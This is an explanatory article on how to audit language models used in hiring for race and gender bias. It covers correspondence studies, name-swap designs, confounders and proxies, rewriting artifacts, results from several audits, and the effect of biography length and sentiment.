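# Controlling for profile content when testing language models for demographic bias

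## How a bias audit works and why profile content matters

A bias audit of a hiring model tests whether the model treats job candidates differently because of their race, ethnicity or gender. The models here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can follow written instructions about a new document. An employer can give such a model a job description and a pile of résumés and ask it to score, recommend or pick candidates. An auditor does the same, but controls what the résumés contain and compares the answers across groups. This control is hard because, besides their names, candidates differ in how much they write, their tone, and their employers, schools and interests, and a model may respond to any of these differences.

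### What the model does and what the auditor compares

Screening is the stage of hiring in which an employer narrows a large pool of applicants to a shortlist. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, place it between sourcing, which attracts applicants, and selection, which includes interviews. They put the average number of candidates per job posting at more than 100, which partly explains the appeal of automation. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report on a case against the software company Workday, cites surveys that found more than 80 percent of US employers use AI tools in hiring. That figure covers AI tools generally, so the share that uses language models could be much lower.

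Older screening software had to learn from past applications that people had rated, but a language model needs only instructions. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) built a simple screening system using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The model received the job requirements, the applicant's résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers, then had to summarise the candidate's qualifications and give a hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a much simpler task. They gave fourteen models a job posting and one candidate at a time, and allowed only a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to offer a phone interview.

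Given such answers, an auditor can compare how often each group does well. Gaebler and colleagues started with this comparison, using ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often received at least a 4, and the groups were nearly level for ratings of at least 3. The estimates were imprecise, but even precise ones would not have shown whether the model was biased, because the applicants were real people and one group may have been better qualified for the job.

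Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, with names and pronouns to match. They also replaced the applicant's college, because a women's college or a historically Black one would have contradicted some of the new names. With the same career presented under every identity, the models of early 2024 generally rated the women and the minority candidates moderately higher. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), the model Nemotron gave one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under names associated with Hispanic men and 85 under names associated with South Asian women. A single résumé illustrates the comparison but tells us little about the average.

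### The correspondence study

Social scientists developed this kind of test for human employers. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes a problem economists faced when they compared Black and white workers in survey data. Employers see much more than researchers do, so two workers who look alike in the data may have looked quite different to whoever hired them. To address this, some researchers sent pairs of trained actors, matched on traits such as height, dialect and dress, to job interviews. Critics doubted that a few days of training could erase the differences between two people. The actors also knew the purpose of the study, which might have influenced how they behaved.

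Correspondence studies avoid both problems by using fictitious applicants. Researchers answer real job advertisements with made-up applications, vary the name and count the replies. British researchers were doing this by 1970. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that some of the early tests gave minority and majority applicants different educational backgrounds, so a gap in replies could have come from the difference in education.

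Bertrand and Mullainathan started with real résumés from two job websites. They removed the names and contact details and sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool. They then changed the schools and past employers so that they could send Boston résumés to employers in Chicago, and Chicago résumés to employers in Boston. They chose the names most distinctive of Black or white babies on Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not reliably associate with the intended race. Maurice and Jerome, for instance, are distinctively Black names by frequency, but many people do not identify them as Black.

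Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements. Each employer typically received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and the researchers randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black-sounding names. This difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight additional years of experience.

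The four résumés each employer received in this experiment differed in content as well as name, so the comparison is fair only because random assignment evened out their content over thousands of applications. In both groups 72 percent of the résumés listed a college degree, and average experience was 7.86 years under white names and 7.83 under Black names. Content still affected the size of the racial gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for white names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for Black names. The gap was therefore about 2.3 points among the weaker résumés and 4.1 among the stronger ones, so using only one of these pools would have changed the published result.

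Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They aimed to send four pairs of applications to each job, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. They chose the rest of the application (high school, degree, work history, page layout) at random and independently of the name, so again the two applications in a pair were not copies of each other. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the white-named applicants and 23.0 percent of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 points, or 9 percent of the Black contact rate. Gao and colleagues, who modelled their audit on this experiment, give the gap as 1.6 points, but the figure in the published article is 2.1.

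Kline and colleagues found no significant average difference by gender. Many employers favoured one gender, but some favoured men and others favoured women, so the differences roughly cancelled out. An audit that reports one average over many employers or occupations can miss such bias.

An employer who receives the same résumé twice under two names will probably become suspicious, but a language model that processes each version in a separate session has no access to the other. Auditors of language models can therefore use a name swap, in which the model receives exactly the same profile under names associated with different groups. Gao and colleagues tested each model on 24,024 such pairs.

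### Confounders, mediators and proxies

A *profile* is the text about a candidate that the model reads, such as a résumé or a short biography. A *group signal* is whatever indicates the candidate's race, ethnicity or gender to the model, usually a name. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses names such as Jamal Jefferson and Emily Koch as explicit signals. It also uses implicit signals, adding an award or a role in an organisation at the end of the résumé to hint at the candidate's group. However, an award may raise the score simply because it is an award. Bertrand and Mullainathan had a similar worry, and chose names over membership in a minority organisation because they thought membership might convey more than race. They acknowledge that some employers may not notice a name or read any race into it, and that people with very distinctive names do not represent their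 whole group.

The remaining terms describe how the rest of the profile can relate to the group. In these audits, a *confounder* is a content difference that happens to go with the group signal in the test set and distorts the signal's measured effect. For example, schooling was unequal in some of the British tests because the researchers wrote the résumés that way, not because of anything about being a minority applicant.

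A *mediator* is a feature through which group membership affects the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, draw the line between the two by asking whether the group attribute can influence the feature: it can influence a mediator and cannot influence a confounder. Their example is a well-known set of admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, where the admission rate for men was 14 percentage points higher than the rate for women. They show that a very small model can reproduce this gap without any direct use of gender. Suppose that half of the women and 70 percent of the men apply to science departments, that science departments admit 80 percent of applicants, and that the other departments admit 10 percent. Then

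- women's admission rate is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45 percent;
- men's admission rate is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59 percent.

All 14 points arise through the choice of department. Plečko and Bareinboim remark that people might accept department choice as a basis for admission even though gender may influence it, but that using gender directly would certainly be unacceptable. Within the model, they also attribute the different choices to social pressure on women, and a reader who considers this may find the 14 points harder to accept.

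A *proxy* is a feature that does not state race or gender but can be used to infer either. Fabris and colleagues mention the languages listed on a résumé, which can correlate strongly with a migration background. Removing the name leaves such features in place. *Beyond the Name* (2026) cites recent work that recovered ethnicity from anonymised résumés using subtle social and cultural markers.

Courts have begun to deal with proxies too, for disability as well as for race and gender. Claims Journal reports that in June 2026 a federal judge allowed a claim to proceed against Workday that alleges its software screens out applicants by "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history. Workday denies the claims and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. Employment gaps are awkward for both sides because an employer may well regard them as information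 about the candidate. Bertrand and Mullainathan used such gaps as one mark of a weaker résumé.

The same feature can have several roles. Biography length, for example, is a confounder if the auditor happened to collect longer texts for men, a mediator if being a woman leads people to write less about themselves, and a proxy if a model can use length to guess the candidate's gender.

### An invented example

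It is unclear whether women actually write shorter professional profiles. Altenburger, De and colleagues (2017), in *Are There Gender Differences in Professional Self-Promotion?*, compared the LinkedIn profiles of women and men from leading US business schools, matched on location, industry, graduation year and earlier experience. The women were less likely to fill in the free-text summary, but among people who wrote one, the researchers found no significant gender difference in length. *Gender Gaps in Online Social Connectivity, Promotion and Relocation Reports on LinkedIn* (2023) cites an earlier finding that points the other way, that women were more likely to complete additional parts of their profiles. The numbers that follow are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

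Suppose a model scores biographies by this rule:

score = 60 + 0.04 × (number of words) − 1 if the candidate is a woman

Women's biographies average 150 words and men's average 200. The average woman scores 60 + 6 − 1 = 65, and the average man scores 60 + 8 = 68. An auditor who compares the two groups without adjusting for biography length finds a raw gap of 3 points. Another auditor runs a single biography through the model twice, changing only the gender. The table gives the scores for a biography of each length.

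| Biography | Candidate is a woman | Candidate is a man |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 65 | 66 |
| 200 words | 67 | 68 |

The score differs by 1 point within either row, and a statistical adjustment for word count would give the same difference. The 3-point gap appears only between the woman's 150-word profile and the man's 200-word profile.

Both auditors calculated correctly. They disagree about the remaining 2 points, which come from 50 words at 0.04 points each. The scoring rule would be the same if longer biographies came from better candidates, if women wrote less because self-promotion had hurt them in the past, or if the auditor had drawn an unrepresentative sample of texts, so the auditors cannot distinguish these cases from the scores.

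## Showing the same profile under different names

The auditor in the invented example did a name swap on one biography, running it through the model twice. A real audit repeats the comparison over hundreds or thousands of profiles and averages the differences. The average estimates the *direct effect* of the group signal, which is the change in the model's output when only the signal in the profile changes.

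### The procedure

An auditor first needs *base profiles*, which contain no name or other group signal and are the shared text for every version of a candidate. For *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had thirteen language models write 700 CVs, ten for each of 70 occupations, and told them to leave out names and gender cues. Gaebler and colleagues started from real applications for teaching jobs. Invented profiles are easier to control, but they may be more uniform than the ones employers receive. Rozado points out that real CVs might contain subtle differences in how men and women describe their work.

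Auditors need to redact real profiles before putting new names on them. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and colleges, along with titles such as "Mr." and the locations of the colleges. Fixed placeholders replaced any mention of a husband or wife, of being a mother or father, and of ethnic background or appearance. They also hid where applicants had worked during college, because a student job in one city could contradict a new college in another. The interview transcripts needed redaction too, since applicants spoke of themselves in the third person when they quoted students or colleagues. The researchers then gave each version one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random without regard to race or gender.

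The next step is to insert the names, using many for each group because an oddity of one name could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the group. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) drew 320 first names from voter and mortgage records, 40 for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. They accepted a name only if, based on the records, a person with that name had at least an 80 percent probability of belonging to the intended group. Gaebler and colleagues sampled 100,000 full names from North Carolina's voter file, trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from them, and used the twenty highest-scoring names for each group.

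A model can fail to associate a name with a race or gender even when the name is distinctive in the records. Gaebler and colleagues therefore gave the models the finished applications and asked only for the applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. Most of the failures came from weaker models that refused to answer or produced nonsense.

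If the model compares candidates side by side, the auditor also has to put each group in each position equally often. The models Rozado tested chose the candidate listed first 63.5 percent of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favored the first position. But in *Can AI Judge You?*, all four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The direction of the order effect evidently varies with the model or the task, so no standard correction will remove it.

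### Why the content cancels

The last step is to subtract and average. For n base profiles and two groups, A and B, the estimate is

D = (1/n) × Σ [yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B)]

where yᵢ(A) is the model's average output for profile i under names from group A, and yᵢ(B) is the same for group B.

Suppose that the output is the sum of a contribution from the content, cᵢ, and a contribution from the name, a or b. The content then cancels in the difference between the two outputs for one profile: (cᵢ + a) − (cᵢ + b) = a − b. In the invented scoring rule, a 200-word biography gets 68 points before any adjustment for gender. Both versions get those 68 points, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the 1-point penalty for women. The effect of sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the text sounds, cancels in the same way, as would 5 points for a famous employer. The auditor doesn't need to measure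 these features or even know which ones affect the score, whereas a statistical adjustment can account only for features that somebody recorded.

Swapping names cancels only the part of the content's effect that is the same under both names. If women lose 0.01 points per word rather than a flat 1 point, the gap is 1.5 points for a 150-word biography and 2 points for a 200-word one, so D depends on which biographies the auditor chose. Employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study behaved somewhat like this, with a larger racial gap among stronger résumés. A name swap therefore measures an average effect for a particular collection of profiles, and the result may differ for another collection.

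Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If scores vary across profiles with standard deviation σ, and the scores of the two versions have correlation ρ, the variance of D is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. For two separate sets of n profiles, it would be 2σ²/n. At a correlation of 0.95, the name swap needs a twentieth as many profiles for the same precision. The number of distinct profiles still limits precision, since a thousand versions of ten profiles cover only ten careers. Gaebler and colleagues therefore grouped all versions of one application together when they calculated their margins of error.

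For yes-or-no answers, pairs in which both versions get the same answer contribute nothing to D. D is therefore the number of pairs in which only the A version gets a yes, minus the number in which only the B version does, all divided by n.

### Results from four audits

Gao and colleagues ran the largest recent hiring study of this kind, with 24,024 Black–white pairs per model. The table gives their results for six of the fourteen models. A positive gap means the model offered more interviews under white names.

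| Model | Yes only under the white name | Yes only under the Black name | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by about as much as the employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. All thirteen later models had a gap below zero. Seven of these gaps were significant at the 1 percent level, two were borderline, and four were indistinguishable from zero. The gender results, from 48,048 pairs and thirteen models, were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten later models favoured women, and two showed no clear difference. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, but seven of the ten gaps were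 smaller than 1 point.

Gao and colleagues read this as a reversal between generations of models. The later models agree on the direction, but only one model represents the earlier generation, and its behaviour seems to depend on the task. In the audit by Gaebler and colleagues, GPT-3.5 shared the other models' moderate preference for women and minority applicants, though the racial gaps were smaller in the two Mistral models. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 with reworded instructions, with résumés only, and with an explicit order to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines. In case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race, they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The direction of the gaps stayed the same in every test, so wording and setting do not explain much of the disagreement with Gao and colleagues. The remaining possible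 explanations are the form of the question, the kind of job and the exact version of the model.

Nghiem and colleagues used biographies from Bias in Bios, a collection that De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced in 2019 to study gender bias in predicting occupations. They took ten biographies of men and ten of women from each of 28 occupations, 560 in all. GPT-4o replaced the names with a placeholder and the pronouns with "they", and the researchers checked the results by hand. They then inserted each of the 320 names into each biography and asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to recommend a salary. They ran each combination twice on each model, for a total of 716,800 prompts.

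They analysed the salaries with a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each biography its own baseline:

salary = overall average + female-name effect + biography effect + error

The biography effect accounts for whatever makes salaries higher for one surgeon's biography than for another's. Because every name appears with every biography, the female-name effect is essentially the average within-profile difference from the previous formula. The regression has a term for the biography but none for the individual name, so the margins of error could be too narrow if some women's names get much lower offers than others.

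When the prompt included a biography, both models usually offered slightly less under women's names. Counting only occupations where the gap was significant, its average size was 1.17 percent for Llama 3 and 0.73 percent for GPT-3.5. When the prompt gave only a name, an occupation and a statement that the candidate had passed the initial screening, the averages were 3.75 and 1.13 percent. These figures do not show that information about a candidate shrinks the gap, because the averages cover different occupations. Without biographies, the gap was significant in twelve occupations for Llama 3 and four for GPT-3.5. That part of the experiment also used far fewer prompts, 17,920 per model, so only larger gaps could reach significance and enter the average.

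A second comparison in the same paper avoids this selection by using a fixed set of 16 occupations with US earnings data. Across these occupations, the average gap rose when the models saw biographies, from 0.14 to 0.40 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 0.42 to 1.01 percent for Llama 3. The experiment therefore does not show that biographies reduce gender bias.

The direction of the bias again depended on the task. When asked to pick one of eight names for a job, with only a statement that the candidates had similar education and experience, GPT-3.5 chose white women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. The same two models then tended to offer women less money. Both models are now old, so these figures may not describe current ones, but the later audits still find that the direction depends on the task.

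Rozado's audit used a *forced choice*, in which the model must pick one candidate and may not declare a tie. It gave each of 22 models 700 pairs of different CVs for the same occupation, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and then repeated each pair with the names exchanged. The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. The preference for women was statistically significant in all 22 models, and in the pooled results for every occupation except carpenter. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and early 2025.

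The two CVs in a pair differed, but the differences in content cancel out. If the model picks the same CV both times, it picks the woman once and the man once. Only pairs in which it picks the same gender twice can move the result away from 50 percent. If W is the share of pairs in which it picks the woman twice and M the share in which it picks the man twice, women receive a share of (1 + W − M)/2 of all choices. A result of 56.9 percent means W exceeds M by 13.8 percentage points. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced the labels between the hidden genders, the difference disappeared.

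When the models rated the same CVs one at a time on a scale from 1 to 10, women's scores were higher by only 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model showed a significant difference. This is compatible with the 56.9 percent result, because a very small bonus for one name can decide a forced choice between two almost equally good CVs. If one CV were clearly stronger, it would win under either name, and the result would be close to 50 percent. Rozado acknowledges that his CVs were of closely similar quality, so the figure would probably be lower than 56.9 percent for a pool of very unequal candidates.

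In a follow-up, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) swapped labels in the same way for decisions beyond hiring. Twenty models chose women 56.4 percent of the time for desirable outcomes, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and men 51.3 percent of the time for undesirable ones, such as a layoff or an eviction. A general preference for women should have produced a similar gap in both kinds of decision, so the wording of the question seems to matter even when the profiles and labels are balanced.

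### When rewriting changes more than the group

The cancellation works only if cᵢ is the same in both versions. Swapping the name in a résumé header keeps it the same. Biographies are harder because pronouns and family details also indicate gender, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite them.

A rewriting model may leave part of the old signal in place. Cotta and Maddison (2025), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, warn that a model may recognise gender from one part of a text and overlook subtle references in another. To reduce this problem, they had the model first strip the gender from the text and then add the new one in a separate step. Auditors who use a neutral placeholder follow a similar sequence. Cotta and Maddison combined answers over several such rewrites to make predictions fairer, and this reduced their measure of bias in 23 of 27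 combinations of task and model. A rewriting model may also fail to produce what the text would have been for a person of the other group. Cotta and Maddison describe the assumption that it can do this as their strongest. Training data seldom contain the same life written both ways, so the model has few examples to learn from.

A language model asked to change one attribute of a text may also change things that should have stayed the same. *RATE* (2024) documents unintended edits to grammar and tone when GPT-4o makes such rewrites. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus switch the gender in biographies of attorneys and paralegals. They caution that edits in one direction may be longer or less fluent than edits in the other, which may need only a small, natural substitution.

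Suppose a model has no gender bias but gives 2 extra points for the smoother prose that a rewriting model produces. It scores a woman's original biography at 70 and the version rewritten to be about a man at 72, so the auditor wrongly reports a 2-point bias against women. *RATE* proposes rewriting the text a second time, back to the original attribute, and comparing the two rewrites. The woman's biography then also scores 72, and the false gap disappears. This depends on both rewrites introducing about the same unwanted changes. *RATE* developed the method for reward models, which score other models' answers during training, but the same logic applies to hiring scores.

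Nghiem and colleagues avoided the asymmetry by neutralising each biography once and inserting all the names into the same neutral text. Any changes GPT-4o made to the prose were therefore the same for men's and women's names. The neutralised biography may differ from the original, so the result may not hold exactly for real biographies, but the comparison between names remains fair.

### What a name conveys besides the group

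Swapping the name on a profile keeps the rest of the profile fixed, but it can change more than the race a reader infers. A distinctively Black or white name also suggests a social class. A Hispanic or Asian name may suggest that the candidate was born abroad or speaks another first language. Nghiem and colleagues also raise the possibility that the gaps they found partly reflect how common each name was in the training data. In all of these cases the name has a real effect on the candidate, but not necessarily because of race.

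An auditor can test how much this matters by signalling the same group in several ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) did so in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled that the user was Black or white through a first name, a stated identity or earlier conversations with real people from the group. For Black users, they also translated the request into African American Vernacular English. They tested LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

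In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two signals of race pointed in opposite directions by more than the margin of error, one indicating that the model favoured Black users and another that it favoured white users. Signals of gender also conflicted in this way in eight of the nine. Tonneau and colleagues then took the direction on which most signals agreed as the reference for each combination. An audit with only one signal would have contradicted that reference in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender.

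Names rarely gave a different result from the majority of signals, and never did for gender. Most of the differing results came from dialect and past conversations. This seems to support name swaps, but the majority can be wrong, and names may have helped to form it, since the researchers used three name lists that affected the answers almost identically. It is also unclear how far the results apply to hiring, where the model reads about a third person instead of advising the user.

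Tonneau and colleagues found two reasons for the conflicting results. Signals contain other features, such as reading difficulty, which predicted the answers in all nine combinations. The signals also differ in strength. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for the user's race and allowed it to answer "unknown", it identified Black users 99.3 percent of the time from a stated identity, but only 8.6 to 35.6 percent of the time from a first name, depending on the list. Gaebler and colleagues got much higher agreement, but they used full names and pronouns and asked directly for the applicant's race and gender.

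When the signal is weak, a model may produce a null result because it has not connected the name with a group. In the salary task, GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,240 more when it inferred that the user was Black than when it inferred that the user was white. Once the regression included this inference, the race the researchers meant to signal made little difference. However, the inference may be an imperfect guide to what happens inside the model. OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers considerably. Checking whether the model connects the names with a group is therefore useful, but it cannot rule out a response to some other feature of the signal.

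### When the average hides single cases

D is an average, so favourable and unfavourable treatment can cancel out, just as differences in content do. A model that adds 10 points for women on half of the profiles and deducts 10 on the other half has a D of zero.

*Can AI Judge You?*, published in November 2026, put 80 Indian names on each résumé, some with surnames of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects. It found no significant association between the type of surname and the score, but some individual scores differed widely. On one résumé for a senior legal job, Nemotron gave 78 points to Sneha Yadav, whose surname the paper classed as from a protected group, and 55 to Sneha Jha, although both had scored 88 on the baseline résumé. The gap was reversed on a surgeon's résumé, where DeepSeek gave 30 points to Rahul Damor, whose surname the paper also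 associated with a protected group, and 70 to Rahul Tiwari. A shortlist cutoff of 60 points would have admitted only one candidate from each pair, though the candidates differed only in surname.

These examples may still be partly due to chance. The researchers picked them afterwards from a very large number of comparisons, and they do not report how much scores vary between repeated runs, which a reader would need to know to judge a gap of 23 points. If each version has r runs and the scores vary between runs with standard deviation s, the difference between the two versions' average scores has a variance of 2s²/r from chance alone. With one run and s = 10, the standard deviation of the difference is 14 points, and a gap of 23 would turn up regularly among hundreds of comparisons. With twenty runs and s = 5, it is only 1.6 points, and chance could hardly explain such a gap. An auditor can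 subtract this chance variance from the observed variance of the profile differences to estimate how much the effect of the name really varies between profiles.

The counts from Gao and colleagues raise the same question on a larger scale. GPT-oss-120b has an average gap of only −0.16 points, but its answer differed between the two names in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7 percent. Gemma-4-31B has an average gap four times as large, but its answer differed in just 2.3 percent of pairs. A small average gap therefore doesn't mean that few candidates would get a different answer under another name. GPT-oss-120b may respond to names in ways that depend on the profile and cancel out on average, or it may give different answers even to the same résumé under the same name. To tell these apart, an auditor would have to submit the unchanged résumé repeatedly and measure how often the answer changes.

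### The pass mark and the quality of the profiles

Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* takes up a deeper problem with tests on human employers, which the economists Heckman and Siegelman raised in 1993. An application never states everything that matters for a job, so the employer has to guess the rest. Even if these guesses are equally favourable on average for both groups, a larger spread in one group can make a fair employer look biased or hide an unfair employer's bias.

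Suppose a candidate passes if the value of the stated content, x, plus the evaluator's guess about unstated qualities reaches a pass mark of 1. The guesses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero in both groups and a standard deviation, σ, of 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B. The probability of passing is then Φ((x − 1)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

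| Value of the stated content | Group A passes | Group B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |

A weak candidate passes only with an unusually good guess, and a strong candidate fails only with an unusually bad one. Both kinds of guess are more common in group B. An audit would therefore show a 9-point advantage for group B if it used only weak profiles and a 9-point advantage for group A if it used only strong ones, even though the stated content was held constant in each case. Neumark stresses that this problem remains even in an ideal study where the groups have identical averages on everything stated and unstated.

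Neumark's correction requires applicants of varying quality, and the numbers above show why. On the scale inside Φ, group A moves from −1 to +1 as the content improves from 0 to 2, while group B moves only from −0.67 to +0.67. Group A's response is 1.5 times as steep, so the auditor can infer that group B's guesses have 1.5 times the spread. Both groups reach a 50 percent chance at the same content value, 1, so the evaluator holds them to the same standard. If the evaluator also deducted 0.2 points from everyone in group B, that group would reach 50 percent only at 1.2, but the steepness would not change. With a single quality level, the auditor could not separate the effect of the deduction from that of the spread.

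The correction assumes that the evaluator gives both groups the same credit for the same improvement in content, which may not hold. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better résumés helped Black applicants less than white applicants. This could be because employers' guesses about Black applicants had a wider spread, or because employers gave them less credit for identical achievements. The second explanation is itself discrimination, but the correction would count it as a difference in spread.

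For a language model, the objection matters when the output involves a cut-off, such as a yes-or-no answer or a shortlist of the top ten. It matters much less for an average of numerical scores, because in this example the average of content plus guess is x for both groups, whatever the spread. The objection can apply even if the model infers nothing about what a résumé leaves out, as long as scores vary more under one group's names than under the other's. This could happen, for example, if some of the first group's names carry strong associations and others carry none.

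Unlike economists who studied employers, auditors of models can ask for a numerical score as often as they like and measure the scatter directly. However, the scores are an imperfect substitute for the decision. *Can AI Judge You?* found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73 points out of 100. With these cut-offs, the balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the yes and the no answers, ranged from 78.4 percent for DeepSeek to 98.7 percent for Nemotron.

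These are reasons to test profiles at several levels of quality. *Can AI Judge You?* created such levels by removing up to three required qualifications from a base résumé or adding up to three desirable ones. For one software job, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after three removals and rose to 81.2 after three additions, but the model shortlisted every version every time. A name that lowered the base résumé's score by 10 points might well have left the answer unchanged. In that case, an audit of yes-or-no answers on that résumé alone would have found no bias. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91 percent of the candidates, which also left little room for a name to change the answer. Testing weaker profiles would show whether a gap between names appears near the cut-off, and testing stronger ones would show whether it closes or changes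 direction above it.

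## Biography length and sentiment

Swapping only the name in a biography keeps its length and tone the same, so neither can create a gap between groups. Both can still affect the gap's size, because a model given little other information about a candidate may rely more on the name. Length and tone also matter when an auditor compares texts written by different people, like the 150-word and 200-word biographies in the invented example. Whether to equalise them depends partly on what the usual measurements capture.

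### What word counts and sentiment scores measure

The simplest measure of length is the number of words. Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, so two biographies with equal word counts can differ in token count if one uses more rare terms. Neither count distinguishes facts from filler, which is a bigger problem. Fifty extra words might describe another job or just add adjectives to the descriptions of jobs already listed.

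A common tool for measuring sentiment is VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert published in 2014. It looks up each word in a list of words that people rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive), adjusts the ratings for words such as "not" and "very", and adds them up. It then converts the total, x, to a score between −1 and 1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

If "friendly" and "confident" both have a rating of 2.2 in the list and the other words have no entry, "She is a friendly engineer" and "She is a confident engineer" each score 2.2 / √(4.84 + 15) = 0.49. An employer might well react to them differently. "She managed a budget of $4 million" would score about zero, although an employer would probably learn more from it than from either of the other two.

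The score also depends on length. If a biography contains one such adjective for every 50 words, a 150-word version has a total of 6.6 and scores 0.86, while a 200-word version has a total of 8.8 and scores 0.92. The density of praise is the same, but the longer text has more adjectives to add up. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results avoids most of this problem.

Average sentiment does not distinguish between kinds of praise. Fabris and colleagues describe a stereotype that associates men with agency, meaning a focus on leadership and achieving goals, and women with communion, meaning warmth and care for others. Both sound positive, but in *Gender and letters of recommendation for academia* (2009), letters described women as more communal and less agentic than men, and communal descriptions were associated with worse hiring decisions. Two sets of letters could therefore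 have the same average sentiment and still lead to different outcomes.

### How women and men describe themselves

Similar differences appear when candidates write about themselves. According to Women in Academia Report's *"Communal" Language on Women's Resumes May Be Preventing Their Success* (2024), Madera and colleagues examined more than 2,500 résumés on the job site Indeed. Women used more communal words than men, whatever the position, but the researchers found no difference in agentic words. They then showed over 300 people fictional résumés that used both kinds of words as often as the real ones did. Half considered the candidate for a human resources job and half for an information technology job. Communal language hurt women's chances of getting the technology job but made no difference for men.

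If a language model reacted as these participants did, swapping names on base profiles with communal words would reveal a gap for the technology job. Removing those words to make the profiles neutral might eliminate the gap, which would hide a penalty that many real women would face.

Avoiding feminine language may not help women either. In *Covering in Cover Letters*, He and Kang (2021) found that women use less feminine language when they apply for male-dominated jobs, and that employers are less likely to hire the women who do this. Fabris and colleagues describe how employers look for agency in leaders but often penalise women who seem more agentic and less warm than the stereotype, which could explain both findings.

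Real résumés cannot show whether women and men describe the same record differently, because their records also differ. Exley and Kessler (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, solved this by giving people a test of 20 maths and science questions. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that they had performed well. They knew that an employer might see one of their answers, and nothing else, before deciding whether to hire them and what to pay. Women rated themselves about 13 points lower than men with the same test score, and the average rating was 53. When participants learned their score and how it compared with others', the gap fell to 7 points.

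The gap was just as large when no employer would see the answers, so strategic boasting by men does not explain it. There was no significant gap on a test of verbal skills, which people stereotypically associate with women, so women do not seem to be more modest in general.

These results suggest a problem with comparing only biographies that sound equally positive. If women rate the same performance lower than men do, then when a woman and a man describe themselves equally positively, the woman is probably the stronger candidate. Sentiment is then a mediator, and holding it fixed means comparing women with less qualified men. A model that scored the two equally might be undervaluing the woman. However, the experiment measured ratings on a scale. Participants also described their performance in their own words, but Exley and Kessler left those answers out of their main analysis because positivity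 is hard to measure in text that also conveys other information.

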